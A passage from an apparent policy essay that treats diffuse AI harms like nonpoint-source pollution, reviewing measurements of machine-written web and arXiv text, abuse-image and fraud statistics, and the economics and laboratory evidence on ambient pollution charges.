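The estimates of the level differ by a factor of three in the first year, but the estimates of the increase are almost the same. False alarms largely cancel out when one year is subtracted from another, provided the detector's error rates stay constant. Those rates may shift as models and writing habits change. Still, a regulator who only wants to know whether a problem is growing can tolerate a less accurate detector than a regulator who wants to charge people for its size.

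*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applied this correction to papers on arXiv, a public server where researchers post their work. Elazar and Antoniak first tested their detectors on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. One method estimates the machine-written share of a whole collection from the adjectives in it. It put that share at 13.1% for review papers, which survey other people's research, and nearly all of that must have been error. The figure for other papers was only 1.9%, so a single error rate for both types would have been badly wrong.

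After correction, this method put the machine-written share of computer science reviews at 28.2% in 2025. Pangram, a commercial detector that had raised no false alarms on the old papers, put it at 43.3%. Both methods are credible and showed a steep rise from 2023, but the gap of 15 percentage points between them is a problem for anyone who needs to know the actual share.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

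The best current data on how much web text involves AI comes from Visokay and colleagues. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, a public web archive, took between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by a model. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

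They improved on earlier work mainly by measuring false alarms on the web itself. They treated almost everything the detector flagged from before 2022 as an error, because language models wrote very little of the web in those years. They had set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of human writing in benchmark texts, but on real web pages it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages in English and another language. The errors tended to cluster on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates.

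To check whether any of the old pages really were machine-written, Visokay and colleagues ran the newest commercial version of Pangram on 20,100 of them. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the main detector had flagged. This is good evidence that the main detector's flags were errors.

The estimate is weaker when the correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is close to zero. For a detector that guesses at random, the denominator is exactly zero and the correction can't be calculated. Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector for English text, but its value on web pages was between −0.06 and 0.04, so the series depends almost entirely on the main detector.

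For pages without English, the main detector's value was 0.37, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of nearly three points in the estimate. The sensitivity figure for these pages comes from text that models wrote around 2023, in a set of languages that leaves out French, Spanish and Japanese. An estimated 17.0% of non-English pages are machine-written, compared with 32.8% of English-only pages. If the detector catches half of the machine-written text in other languages, rather than the 36% that the calculation assumes, the non-English estimate would fall from 17% to roughly 12%.

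The series also leaves out many of the places where small deployments might do the most damage. It doesn't cover pages behind logins, most major social media platforms or texts shorter than 500 characters, such as individual reviews and comments. Numbers for those places are older. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that models wrote about 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024, but nearly a year of that period came before ChatGPT's release.

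### A total that needs no detector

A single website is a better analogue for a lake than the whole web, which has no clear boundary. arXiv, for example, has recorded exactly how many papers people submit each month since 1991.

Contaldi (2026) used these records to look for an effect of AI without asking whether AI wrote any particular paper. The method was to fit a trend to submissions from January 2022 to November 2025, allowing for seasons and the number of weekdays in each month, and compare later months with it. From December 2025 to September 2026, papers outside computer science ran 17% above the trend. Mathematics ran 27% above it. (Contaldi had an AI agent carry out the analysis and write the first draft, under supervision.)

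Mathematics submissions without a computer science label rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. About two-thirds of the increase came from growth in the number of distinct authors rather than in papers per author, which looks a lot like runoff. arXiv had blamed rising submissions partly on a few people who submitted very many papers, and from October 2026 it limited each person to two new submissions a month. If Contaldi is right, that limit addresses the smaller part of the problem, at least in mathematics.

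The surge might not be entirely due to AI. It began shortly after companies released models that can work on their own for long periods, and it was larger in theoretical fields than in experimental ones, as one would expect if models were helping people write papers. But in the one survey that Contaldi cites, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular AI coding agent, even though mathematics had the largest increase. The surge is also not a measure of harm, since some of the extra papers may be good mathematics.

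### Counts of abuse images

The most detailed public series on sexual deepfakes covers only imagery of children. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse and identified 4,586 of them, or 1%, as realistic AI-generated images, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. It also found 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 in 2024. The combined total of 8,029 images and videos was a 14% increase, according to Desmarais (2026). The number of reports that contained AI material rose by 154%, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

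These figures all describe the same charity's work in the same year, but how fast the problem seems to be growing depends heavily on which figure is used. The 2024 totals marked "about" in the table are calculated from the 14% increase.

| What the charity counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with AI material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
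| AI images alone | about 7,030 | 4,586 | about −35% |

So the number of still images apparently fell by a third in a year that produced headlines about a surge. It then rose again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives 6,310 images for the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 for all of 2025. (The charity's own page has 4,586 for that year, a small discrepancy that makes the increase 38% instead of 40%.)

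Swings like these probably reflect where people look as much as how much material exists. Desmarais writes that the 2025 count came from user reports. In 2023, by contrast, analysts searched a single dark-web forum and found 20,254 AI-generated images posted in one month. They classed 2,562 as criminal "pseudo-images", according to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*. That is more than half of the 2025 total.

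The analysts are probably missing a growing share of synthetic images. IWF explains that they often recognise an image as synthetic only because they already know the victim from earlier photographs. If they are missing more fakes, the official 1% could stay flat while the true share rises.

A smaller series counts victims instead of images. Children in Britain can use Report Remove to get sexual images of themselves taken down, and since 2025 they have been able to say whether they think an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* gives 397 reports of images the child thought were fake for 2025 and 420 for the first half of 2026. This is closer to a measure of harm, but it includes every kind of image editing and covers only children who know about the service and are willing to use it. No comparable count exists here for adults.

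### Fraud statistics and incident databases

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime from the American public. Its report for 2025 was the first to count AI separately. According to PPC Land, 22,364 of about a million complaints (2.2%) referred to AI, and these accounted for 893 million of the 20.9 billion dollars in losses (4.3%).

The figures depend on what victims notice and mention. Someone who answers a fluent email from a fake bank can't tell whether a model wrote it, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports the bureau's warning that the numbers may be too low. Some could also be too high, because a victim might mention AI when the fraudster was selling shares in an imaginary AI company, or might mistake a good mimic for a cloned voice. Nobody has published the sensitivity or specificity of victims' reports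 of AI use, so the correction for detectors can't be applied here.

Total losses rose by 26% in 2025, or about 4.3 billion dollars. Even if all losses in the AI category were new, they would explain only a fifth of that increase. A regulator would be seriously mistaken to blame the whole rise on AI, although hidden uses of AI could account for some of the rest.

AI incident databases cover a wider range of harms. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, drawn largely from news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that searches the news automatically. These databases help identify what kinds of things go wrong, but they are much less useful for measuring total harm, because journalists cover a fake video of a celebrity but usually not ten thousand fake restaurant reviews. A rise in entries may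 mean more harm or more journalists covering AI. Saeri and colleagues turned to expert opinion partly because measured data on many AI risks is limited.

### From a total to small deployments

None of these series measures how much harm comes from small deployments. Even a text detector that identified the model perfectly couldn't determine where it was running, because the same Llama model can write the same sentence on a laptop or on a large company's servers.

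The abuse-image counts have the same gap, because the total of 4,586 images does not separate those made by small deployments from those made through commercial services. IWF describes offenders who fine-tune models themselves on photographs of particular children, which is a typical small deployment. But IWF also found subscription websites that let customers generate such images, and these are businesses with servers and payment records.

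Measuring the total also requires subtracting the harm that would have happened without AI. Fraudsters were stealing billions of dollars before language models existed, and some scammers who now use AI would otherwise have written their emails by hand. Similarly, the share of machine-written web pages doesn't show how many of those pages a person would have written anyway. Contaldi comes closest to solving this problem by estimating how many papers people would have submitted if the old trend had continued.

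Suppose the FBI's figure of 893 million dollars is correct. If half of that money would have been lost even without AI, and small deployments caused between 5% and 50% of the rest, those deployments cost victims between about 22 million and 223 million dollars. The percentages are invented, since nobody has measured them, but they show how a regulator could have a precise-looking total and still face a tenfold range for the losses from small deployments.

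Where factories and farms both pollute a river, officials can subtract the metered discharges from the total and treat the remainder as mostly runoff. Hosting companies could help narrow the range for AI in a similar way, by searching their logs for known scam messages or fake articles and reporting how many their own models had written. The companies would have to keep the logs, which would reduce privacy, and a scammer could defeat a simple search by rewording the text. None of the series above is based on such logs.

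Timing may also indicate the source of the surge in arXiv papers. The surge began within a few months of the model releases that Contaldi links to it. Small deployments tend to run older models, so hosted services probably account for most of the surge. This inference is weaker if researchers install new open-weight models sooner than other people do, which seems likely.

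## How does charging polluters for total pollution work?

Once a regulator can measure total pollution, it can use an ambient charge to give each contributor a reason to care about that total. Every member of a group pays according to the total, whatever that member did. There is a good economic argument for this, from research on how to pay people who work in teams, though it may seem perverse to bill a careful farmer for a neighbour's phosphorus.

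### Why an exact split fails

Ten partners might run a business together, each able to see how much it earns but not how hard the others work. Ideally, each partner would work another hour whenever the money it brings in is worth more than the partner's effort. But if they split the earnings equally, they free-ride, just as farms do when they share a pollution bill.

Dividing the money differently doesn't help. Holmstrom (1982) proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that no rule that pays out exactly what the team earns can lead every member to put in the right effort. If the rule has no sudden jumps, a member chooses the right effort only when an extra dollar of team earnings raises that member's own pay by a dollar. This can't be true for every member at once, because the team has only one extra dollar to share.

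A rule with jumps, such as a large bonus for reaching a sales target, needs a longer proof, which *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) works through. At the ideal level of effort, the last dollar of earnings takes about a dollar's worth of effort, whoever earns it. If one partner slacks enough to lower earnings by a dollar, that partner saves about a dollar's worth of effort and must lose at least that much in pay to be deterred. But nobody knows who slacked, so all ten partners must lose at least a dollar each. Total pay would then have to fall by about ten dollars, but under an exact split it falls only by the one dollar of lost earnings.

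The solution is to let money leave the group. In Border's example, partners are paid only if earnings reach the ideal level, and each then receives a fixed sum worth a little more than their effort. Anyone who slacks therefore loses their whole pay. The team always earns more than its members receive, so an outsider can keep the difference. Holmstrom concluded that this gives firms with a separate owner an advantage over partnerships.

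The theorem assumes a single measure of the team's result. According to a later paper, *Joint Production in Teams*, an exact split can usually work if there are enough separate measures. The number of measures must exceed the members' total number of choices divided by one less than the number of members. For ten members with one choice each, that is 10/9, so two measures would be enough. Extra measures presumably help because the pattern of a shortfall helps identify who caused it. A river authority that measures both nitrogen and phosphorus might learn something about which farms were careless, unless all the farms release the two in the same proportion.

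### Segerson's scheme

With river pollution, the regulator can be the outsider who collects the extra money. Segerson adapted Holmstrom's idea to runoff in the 1985 paper, which became a journal article in 1988. Each polluter's payment depends on x, the pollution measured in the water:

- payment = t × (x − target) + k, if x is above the target
- payment = t × (x − target), if x is at or below the target

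Here t is a charge per unit, and k is a fixed penalty for missing the target. Below the target, the payment is negative, so the polluter receives a subsidy. The regulator can use t alone, k alone or both.

To see how a polluter would respond, let a be its effort to reduce pollution, C(a) the cost of that effort, and F the chance that the group meets its target. On average, the polluter pays t × (expected x − target) + k × (1 − F). It wants to minimise this payment plus C(a), so it increases its effort until a little more would cost as much as it saves:

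C′(a) = t × (fall in expected x per extra unit of effort) + k × (rise in F per extra unit of effort)

C′(a) is the cost of the last unit of effort. The best level of effort for society is the one at which this cost equals the damage that the last unit prevents. The regulator therefore has to set t and k so that the right-hand side equals that damage.

For example, suppose that at the best level an extra unit of effort removes one unit of pollution, prevents 4 dollars of damage, and raises the chance of meeting the target by five percentage points. A charge of t = 4 dollars would work without a penalty. So would a penalty of 80 dollars without a charge, because 5% of 80 is 4, or a charge of 2 dollars combined with a penalty of 40 dollars.

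These options give polluters the same incentive but affect the public budget differently. The government may owe large subsidies after a year of low pollution if it uses the charge alone, but it never owes anything if it uses only a penalty. Combining the two keeps subsidies small, and the penalty provides the rest of the incentive.

Free-riding disappears because each polluter pays for the full harm of each extra unit it emits, rather than a share of it. If ten polluters each pay $4 for the same unit, the regulator collects $40 for $4 of damage. Segerson saw no reason for the regulator's receipts to have to equal the damage, so Holmstrom's theorem doesn't rule out the scheme.

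### Ten polluters on one river

Suppose ten polluters each release 10 units into a river, for a total of 100, and each unit does 4 dollars of damage. Cutting *a* units costs a polluter *a*²/2 dollars, so the last unit cut costs about *a* dollars. Each polluter should therefore cut 4 units, the point where the last cut costs about as much as the damage it prevents. This costs each polluter 8 dollars and leaves 60 units in the river. The cuts and the remaining damage together cost 320 dollars, compared with 400 dollars of damage with no cuts.

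A regulator can set the target at 60 units and charge each of ten polluters 4 dollars for every unit of total pollution above it. Each polluter then saves 4 dollars for every unit it cuts, so it cuts 4 units, and the total falls from 100 to 60. If the regulator instead splits the 4 dollars ten ways, each polluter saves only 40 cents per unit and cuts 0.4 units, which leaves 96 units in the river.

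When total pollution is 60 units, nobody pays anything. If bad weather adds 5 units, each polluter owes 20 dollars, and the group pays 200 dollars for 20 dollars of extra damage. If good weather removes 5 units, the regulator pays the polluters 200 dollars.

With the per-unit charge, cutting 4 units is a polluter's best choice whatever the others do. A fixed penalty doesn't have this advantage. Suppose the regulator fines everyone 10 dollars whenever the total exceeds 60. If a polluter's nine neighbours each cut 4 units, it will do the same, because the cut costs 8 dollars and the fine is 10. If the neighbours do nothing, a single polluter can't bring the total below 90, so it will also do nothing and pay the fine.

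Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning no polluter can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The survey *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management* (Segerson, 2022) treats this as a general weakness of all-or-nothing rewards and penalties. The group may settle into the bad equilibrium, and small mistakes can upset the good one.

### Fining one polluter at random

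A regulator could also fine one polluter instead of all of them. Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004), in *Collective versus Random Fining*, describe a scheme that Xepapadeas proposed in 1991. The regulator subsidises pollution cuts. If the group misses its target, the regulator fines one polluter at random and shares the fine among the others. Xepapadeas argued that this would give polluters the right incentive while keeping the budget balanced.

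That would contradict Holmstrom's theorem. If the fine is 90 dollars, each of the ten polluters has a one-in-ten chance of losing 90 dollars and a nine-in-ten chance of gaining 10, for an average of zero. A risk-neutral polluter, who cares only about the average, will therefore ignore the fine.

Economists have proposed two solutions. Kritikos showed in 1993 that random fines can work if the regulator keeps the money. In the ten-polluter example, without subsidies, a polluter saves 8 dollars by doing nothing and has a one-in-ten chance of being fined, so the fine would have to exceed 80 dollars. Herriges, Govindasamy and Shogren found in *Budget Balancing Incentive Mechanisms* (1992) that the regulator can keep the budget balanced if polluters are sufficiently risk-averse. Such polluters would rather clean up than face the lottery, even if it costs them nothing on average.

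Their argument builds on *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987), which proposed a harsher contract, called a "massacre", that punishes everyone except one member when the result is poor. This contract can produce the ideal effort in a wider range of cases than any other that balances the budget. A legislature seems unlikely to pass it for farmers, though. Even the milder random fine might be politically unattractive, according to *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden* (Karp, 1998).

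### Charging for the damage itself

In the example so far, every unit does 4 dollars of damage, so the regulator can set the charge without knowing what clean-up costs. Setting the charge is harder if each extra unit does more damage than the last. Suppose x units in the river do x²/30 dollars of damage in total. The next unit then does x/15 dollars of damage, which is 4 dollars when the river holds 60 units but nearly 7 dollars when it holds 100.

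To set the charge, the regulator would now have to know the best total, which depends on clean-up costs. If cleaning up costs twice as much as the regulator believes, the best total is 75 units instead of 60. A fixed charge of 4 dollars would then leave 80 units.

Hansen (1998), in *A Damage Based Tax Mechanism for Regulation of Non-Point Emissions*, proposed a charge based on damage, so the regulator doesn't need to know polluters' clean-up costs. In the example, the regulator would bill each polluter for all the damage to the river, x²/30. Each polluter would then weigh its own clean-up costs against the actual damage from its next unit of pollution, and total pollution would settle at 75.

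The drawback is that polluters now need to predict one another's behaviour. If the others clean up a lot, each additional unit of pollution does less harm, so a polluter has less reason to cut its own. Some schemes make a polluter's best choice independent of what the others do, but when each additional unit does more harm than the last, these schemes require information about each firm and different rates for different firms (Hansen, 2002, *Regulation of Non-Point Emissions*).

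### What happens if polluters cooperate?

Everything so far assumes that polluters act separately. If the ten polluters in the original example make a pact, each unit that one of them cuts saves the group 40 dollars, because all ten bills fall by 4 dollars. Even the tenth unit costs only about 10 dollars to cut, so they cut all their pollution. Each polluter spends 50 dollars on clean-up and receives a subsidy of 240 dollars.

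The river is now perfectly clean, but the group spends 500 dollars to prevent 400 dollars of damage, so society would have been better off without the charge. The regulator also pays out 2,400 dollars in subsidies.

Millock and Salanié (2005), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, showed that when polluters cooperate fully, each needs to be charged only the ordinary rate divided by the number of polluters. In the example, this is 40 cents per unit, the same rate that failed when polluters acted alone. A unit cut by one member saves the group 4 dollars, so each member cuts 4 units. Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2016), in *Nonpoint source pollution*, call a version of this charge the "Average Pigouvian Tax".

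| Charge on each polluter | How they act | Cut by each | Units left | Damage plus clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Separately | 0 | 100 | $400 |
| $0.40 per unit | Separately | 0.4 | 96 | $385 |
| $0.40 per unit | All together | 4 | 60 | $320 |
| $4 per unit | Separately | 4 | 60 | $320 |
| $4 per unit | In pairs | 8 | 20 | $400 |
| $4 per unit | All together | 10 | 0 | $500 |

The regulator therefore needs to know how well the polluters cooperate, because the full charge does society no good if they cooperate even in pairs. Cooperation is also hard for an outsider to observe. Millock and Salanié describe an industrial estate in Gujarat with more than 400 chemical plants, whose trade association used small fines and fees to make members clean up. The plants could monitor one another much more easily than a distant agency could monitor them.

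Abolishing the subsidy helps, because a group that pays nothing below the target has less reason to go far below it. Hansen proposed a floor on payments for this reason, but it doesn't fully solve the problem when the weather is uncertain. If the weather adds or removes 5 units with equal probability, and the charge of 4 dollars applies only above 60, polluters who act separately leave an average of 65 units in the river. A group that cooperates leaves 55, because it wants a margin against bad weather. Millock and Salanié proved that, with a noisy measurement, no bounded charge based on the total is efficient both for polluters who cooperate and for those who act separately.

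The regulator also cannot simply let groups choose between a high rate and a low one. Polluters who act separately would accept the high rate only if they also received a lump sum, and a cooperative group would find that offer even more attractive because it copes better with a high rate.

Millock and Salanié propose letting polluters choose between the low charge on the total and an ordinary tax on their own metered pollution. In the example, the metered tax costs each polluter 32 dollars, including clean-up. Under the 40-cent charge on the total, a member of a cooperative group also pays 32 dollars, but a polluter in a group that doesn't cooperate pays more than 38, so that group would choose the meters. Offering the choice saves money on meters if many groups cooperate, but it requires metering to be possible at a reasonable price, which it isn't in the hardest cases.

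Cooperation may also be less common in large groups. Sarr, Cochard and Rozan (2021) varied group size in *Is the Average Pigouvian Tax Robust* and found less cooperation and a less efficient averaged charge in larger groups.

### What everyone would need to know

Segerson's scheme doesn't require the regulator to watch any farm, but setting the rates can take a lot of information. The regulator may need to know the cost of clean-up, the damage from pollution, and how each farm's efforts affect the water, which would require a model of the watershed. The best rates may also differ between farms, and Segerson warned that the law might not allow this. Setting the rates is easier if each unit of pollution does the same damage, because the best rate for every farm is then equal to that damage.

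Polluters also need to know how their runoff affects the river. A farmer who believes that only half of the phosphorus leaving a field reaches the river will treat a 4-dollar charge as a 2-dollar one, and cut half as much in the example. A farmer who sees no connection will treat the charge as a fixed cost, like rent, and do nothing. Ribaudo and colleagues at the USDA Economic Research Service concluded that the regulator would have to understand both how runoff works and what each farmer believes about it.

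This objection gets stronger as the group grows. In theory, the per-unit charge works for a group of any size, because a polluter who cuts one unit always saves 4 dollars. But in a large group, people may not notice their own small effect on the total. Karp accepts that an ambient charge probably wouldn't work for motorists, who are so numerous that each can reasonably treat air pollution as fixed. For farmers, Karp suggests measuring smaller areas, such as a single watershed, where a few polluters can see that their actions matter.

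### Paying for the weather

Even a polluter who understands the charge may dislike the risk of an unpredictable bill. In the ten-polluter example, the weather can add or subtract 20 dollars from each bill, which is more than the 8 dollars each polluter spends on clean-up. With ten thousand polluters and a target of 60,000 units, a 5% overshoot would cost each polluter 12,000 dollars, while its own four-unit cut would lower its bill by only 16 dollars.

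According to Ribaudo and colleagues, an ambient charge on its own can reach an average pollution target at the lowest cost only if polluters are risk-neutral and share the regulator's expectations. Risk-averse farmers would prefer rules or charges on their inputs and methods, which they control.

Segerson suggested keeping a running account for each polluter, so that credits from good years offset charges from bad ones. Cooperation also reduces the risk. At 40 cents per unit, 5 extra units cost each polluter only 2 dollars. Millock and Salanié found that the averaged charge becomes more attractive as risk-averse polluters cooperate better. More elaborate formulas could in theory also limit the risk, but they tend to involve enormous penalties that are very unlikely to be imposed, and they require the regulator to know exactly how the measurement errors are distributed.

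Another approach is to design the charge so that nobody pays anything as long as pollution follows the planned path. Athanassoglou (2009), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Pollution Control Policy*, shows that this can work over time when pollution builds up predictably. When pollution changes randomly, polluters in the model usually pay something on average, and they pay more when pollution is more variable.

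### Is the bill fair, and how large is it?

The charge can be harsh on a polluter whose neighbours don't respond to it. If one of the ten polluters cuts 4 units and the other nine do nothing, the river holds 96 units and each polluter owes 144 dollars. The one that cut has also spent 8 dollars on clean-up, so it pays 152 dollars in total, more than any of its neighbours. It is still better off than if it hadn't cut, because its bill would then have been 160 dollars.

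Segerson acknowledged that polluters would sometimes pay for things outside their control and sometimes receive credit they had done nothing to earn. The regulator could give "good" polluters better rates, but it would first have to identify them. Sarr and colleagues doubt that a full charge on every polluter is feasible.

The total bill may also far exceed the damage. If the regulator charges for every unit of pollution instead of only those above the target, each of the ten polluters pays 240 dollars at the ideal level of pollution. Together they pay 2,400 dollars for 240 dollars of damage. A tax on each polluter's own metered pollution would cost each of them 24 dollars.

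The regulator could refund the expected bill as a lump sum, which is effectively what subtracting the target does. Karp worries that the government may not keep its promise about refunds. If pollution falls unexpectedly, the government has to pay polluters more than it planned, and it may be tempted to change the rules.

Karp therefore considered a charge without a refund. Its rate rises while pollution is above the target and falls while pollution is below it. Polluters who anticipate this have an extra reason to clean up, because cleaning up lowers the future rate. This incentive is stronger with an ambient charge than with a metered tax, because each polluter pays the rate on the whole river's pollution, so the regulator can reach the same target with a lower rate.

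If X is the target, n the number of polluters, r the yearly interest rate that polluters use to discount the future, and α the speed at which the charge adjusts, the rates settle at:

- ambient charge = full-information rate − αX/r
- metered tax = full-information rate − αX/(rn)

The full-information rate, which the regulator would charge if it knew everyone's costs and pollution, is 4 dollars in the example. If the interest rate is 5% and the charge rises by about a third of a cent per year for each unit above the target (α = 0.003125), the ambient charge settles at 25 cents per unit and the metered tax at about 3.63 dollars. Each polluter then pays 15 dollars under the ambient charge and about 22 dollars under the metered tax, so polluters could be better off if the regulator can't measure their individual pollution.

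This result depends on how quickly the charge adjusts. If the charge rises by only a quarter of a cent, the ambient bill is 60 dollars and the metered bill is still about 22. The ambient bill is more likely to be the smaller one when there are few polluters, they are patient, and the rate adjusts quickly. Karp also found other possible equilibria with higher rates. Some firms may not think ahead at all, which is how Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013) explain part of the variation in long-run rates in their laboratory tests.

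### Who stays in business?

A charge can give existing farms the right incentive to clean up and still lead the wrong farms to close. For example, a farm on the same river might earn 200 dollars before clean-up. At the ideal level of pollution, it spends 8 dollars on clean-up and does 24 dollars of damage, so society gains from keeping it open. But a charge of 240 dollars without a refund would drive it out of business.

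Subtracting the target creates the opposite problem. A farm that earns 10 dollars before clean-up should close, since it costs society 32 dollars in clean-up and damage. But it pays no charge when total pollution meets the target, so it makes 2 dollars after clean-up and stays open.

Ribaudo and colleagues propose correcting this with separate lump-sum payments. The regulator could tax farms on land that should not be in production, or pay their owners to retire it. It could also refund the expected charge to farms that should stay open but would otherwise close. To do this well, the regulator would have to know which farms should stay open, which requires some of the farm-by-farm information that the ambient charge was meant to make unnecessary.

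## Have charges on total pollution worked in practice?

Charges on total pollution have worked well in laboratory experiments, where students play polluters. There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory because governments have rarely tried them. Two American farm programmes come close to using such a charge, one for selenium in California and one for phosphorus in Florida. Pollution fell a lot in both places, but both programmes also relied on other rules, so it is hard to tell how much the charges contributed.

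### Students as polluters

In a typical experiment, each student runs an imaginary firm and chooses how much to produce. Producing more earns more, up to a point, but it also adds pollution. A computer adds up the group's pollution and charges every student for each unit above a target. The students take home money in proportion to their firms' earnings, so a bad decision reduces their pay.

*Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards* (Spraggon, 1998) tested four versions of Segerson's scheme on groups of six students. Some versions brought the group's total pollution to the target, even when the measurement was uncertain, but none made every student comply. Some students polluted too much and others too little, so a student who made the ideal choice could still owe a large fine.

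In a separate analysis of individual choices, Spraggon (2002) found that 66.7% of students behaved as if they wanted to maximise their own earnings, 27.8% seemed to have some other aim, and 5.6% chose at random. The theory assumes that everyone tries to maximise their own earnings. If two-thirds of people do, only about one in eleven groups of six would consist entirely of such people, so it is encouraging that the totals still came out right.

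The design of the charge matters too. *Efficiency of Nonpoint Source Pollution Instruments* (Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas, 2005) compared several instruments in a setting where the polluters also suffered from the pollution. Taxes on total pollution and on inputs were both very efficient. A group fine helped, but less reliably. A version of the tax on total pollution that also paid subsidies when pollution fell below the target left the group worse off than no policy. This is another reason to drop the subsidies from Segerson's formula.

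### Cutting subsidies instead of charging a tax

Farmers are used to receiving money from the government, and a new tax on them would be unpopular. In *Experimental Evidence on Policy Approaches That Link Agricultural Subsidies to Water Quality*, Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer tested whether a government could threaten to cut existing subsidies instead. In 2016 they put 156 students into groups of six and had each group play five rounds under each of four policies.

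Without any policy, a student earned the most by using 6 units of input, which released 6 units of pollution. Each unit of pollution did 52 points of damage. Cutting the first unit of input cost a student 10 points, the second 30 and the third 50, so the ideal was for every student to cut 3 units, leaving 18 units of pollution in the river. Students could also halve their pollution by buying a clean technology for 150 points, but cutting input from 6 units to 3 achieved the same reduction for 90.

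Under the tax, everyone paid 52 points for each unit above 18. Under the subsidy cut, everyone started with a 400-point subsidy and lost 52 points for each unit above 18, until it ran out. The last policy was the same as the subsidy cut, except that anyone who bought the clean technology kept the whole subsidy whatever the group did.

| Policy | Average pollution | Students buying the technology | Efficiency |
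|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 3% | 6% |
| Tax | 19.5 | 9% | 75% |
| Subsidy cut | 19.7 | 7% | 77% |
| Subsidy cut with exemption | 20.0 | 50% | 38% |

Efficiency here is the share of the possible gain to society that a policy achieved. It is 0% if everyone maximises their own earnings with no policy in place and 100% if everyone makes the ideal choice.

The tax brought pollution close to the ideal but achieved only three-quarters of the possible gain. If the students had shared the cuts evenly, a total of 19.5 units would have achieved nearly all of it. Instead, some cut too much and others too little, which raised the total cost because each further cut costs more than the last.

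The subsidy cut did as well as the tax. In theory, a group could still settle at 36 units of pollution, because the subsidy is gone once pollution passes about 26 units and nobody then has a reason to pollute less. On average, the groups stayed far below 36. The policy would only affect farmers who receive enough subsidy to care about losing it. Palm-Forster and colleagues think many American farmers do, since crop insurance subsidies alone averaged about $19,000 per insured producer in 2013.

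The exemption addresses the complaint that a careful farmer shouldn't pay for careless neighbours. But it halved efficiency in the experiment, because half of the students bought an expensive technology to protect themselves. Students who had paid penalties in earlier rounds were more likely to buy it. This result depends heavily on the technology's price. At 50 points instead of 150, buying it would have been better for society as well.

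### When polluters can talk

Theory predicts that polluters who cooperate will clean up too much under a full charge. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008) found this with groups of six students in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*. Students polluted about the ideal amount when they couldn't talk to one another and considerably less when they could. A lower charge corrected the problem.

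This lower charge depends on cooperation, so Sarr and colleagues tested whether polluters would still cooperate if they had to pay to talk. Groups of eight students could hold a three-minute online chat after every fourth round. Free chats led to large cuts in pollution, but the cuts were smaller when each chat cost a student 200 points, about 70% of what full cooperation was worth in a round.

Some groups could vote on whether to talk, with only those in favour paying. They often voted against it, especially when the price was 200 points. When a majority voted to talk, pollution fell about as much as when talking was free. The difficulty was therefore getting groups to agree to talk, which is an obstacle for polluters who have no other reason to meet.

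In the 2021 test of group size, Sarr and colleagues compared groups of four and eight students under the lower charge, with free chats. They also measured how much a student would lose by cooperating when no one else did, compared with not cooperating either.

| Group | Loss from cooperating alone | Ideal pollution per student | Actual pollution per student | Choices that met the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
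| Four students | 22.5% | 8 | 8.6 | 78.7% |
| Eight students | 32.2% | 8 | 10.6 | 59.9% |
| Eight students, less harmful pollution | 10.4% | 13 | 13.7 | 84.9% |

When cooperating alone meant only a small loss, the larger groups cooperated about as well as the small ones. Fear of being the only one to cooperate may therefore matter more than the number of people. Sarr and colleagues suggest this explains why the lower charge did so well in the 2008 experiment, where the loss was only about 3%.

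The loss tends to grow with the size of the group. Extending the payoffs from the first two rows to a very large group gives a loss of about 48%. Cooperation also weakened slightly over the rounds, even though the students kept talking.

### Unequal polluters and missing information

Real farms differ in size. *Ambient-Based Pollution Mechanisms* (Suter, Vossler and Poe, 2009) found that the mix of firm sizes significantly changed what groups did, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, though in theory it shouldn't affect how well the charge works. In six sessions with unequal polluters, *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents* (Spraggon, 2003) found that a suitable charge could still bring them to the target.

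Students in experiments usually know exactly how their choices affect everyone's bill, whereas farmers have to guess. When Spraggon gave students less information in a later experiment, the groups' totals did not change significantly. Efficiency fell, though, because individual choices became more random or too low, and a regulator who measured only pollution in the river would have missed this.

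These experiments are good evidence that people respond to a charge on total pollution even when nobody can see what each person does, but weaker evidence of how thousands of strangers would respond. The groups were small, the computer had a record of who belonged to each one, and nobody could leave or hide. The tests by Palm-Forster and by Sarr also left out weather, which can distort the pollution reading.

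### Selenium from the Grassland farms

The Grassland Drainage Area is 97,000 acres of irrigated land in California's dry San Joaquin Valley, where the main crop at the time was cotton. Irrigation water dissolves natural selenium in the soil, and farmers have to drain this water to keep their fields from becoming waterlogged and salty. In 1983 scientists found deformed bird embryos at a reservoir elsewhere in the valley and traced the deformities to selenium in farm drainage. The Grassland farms had not caused this, but their own drainage ran through a large wetland on its way to the San Joaquin River.

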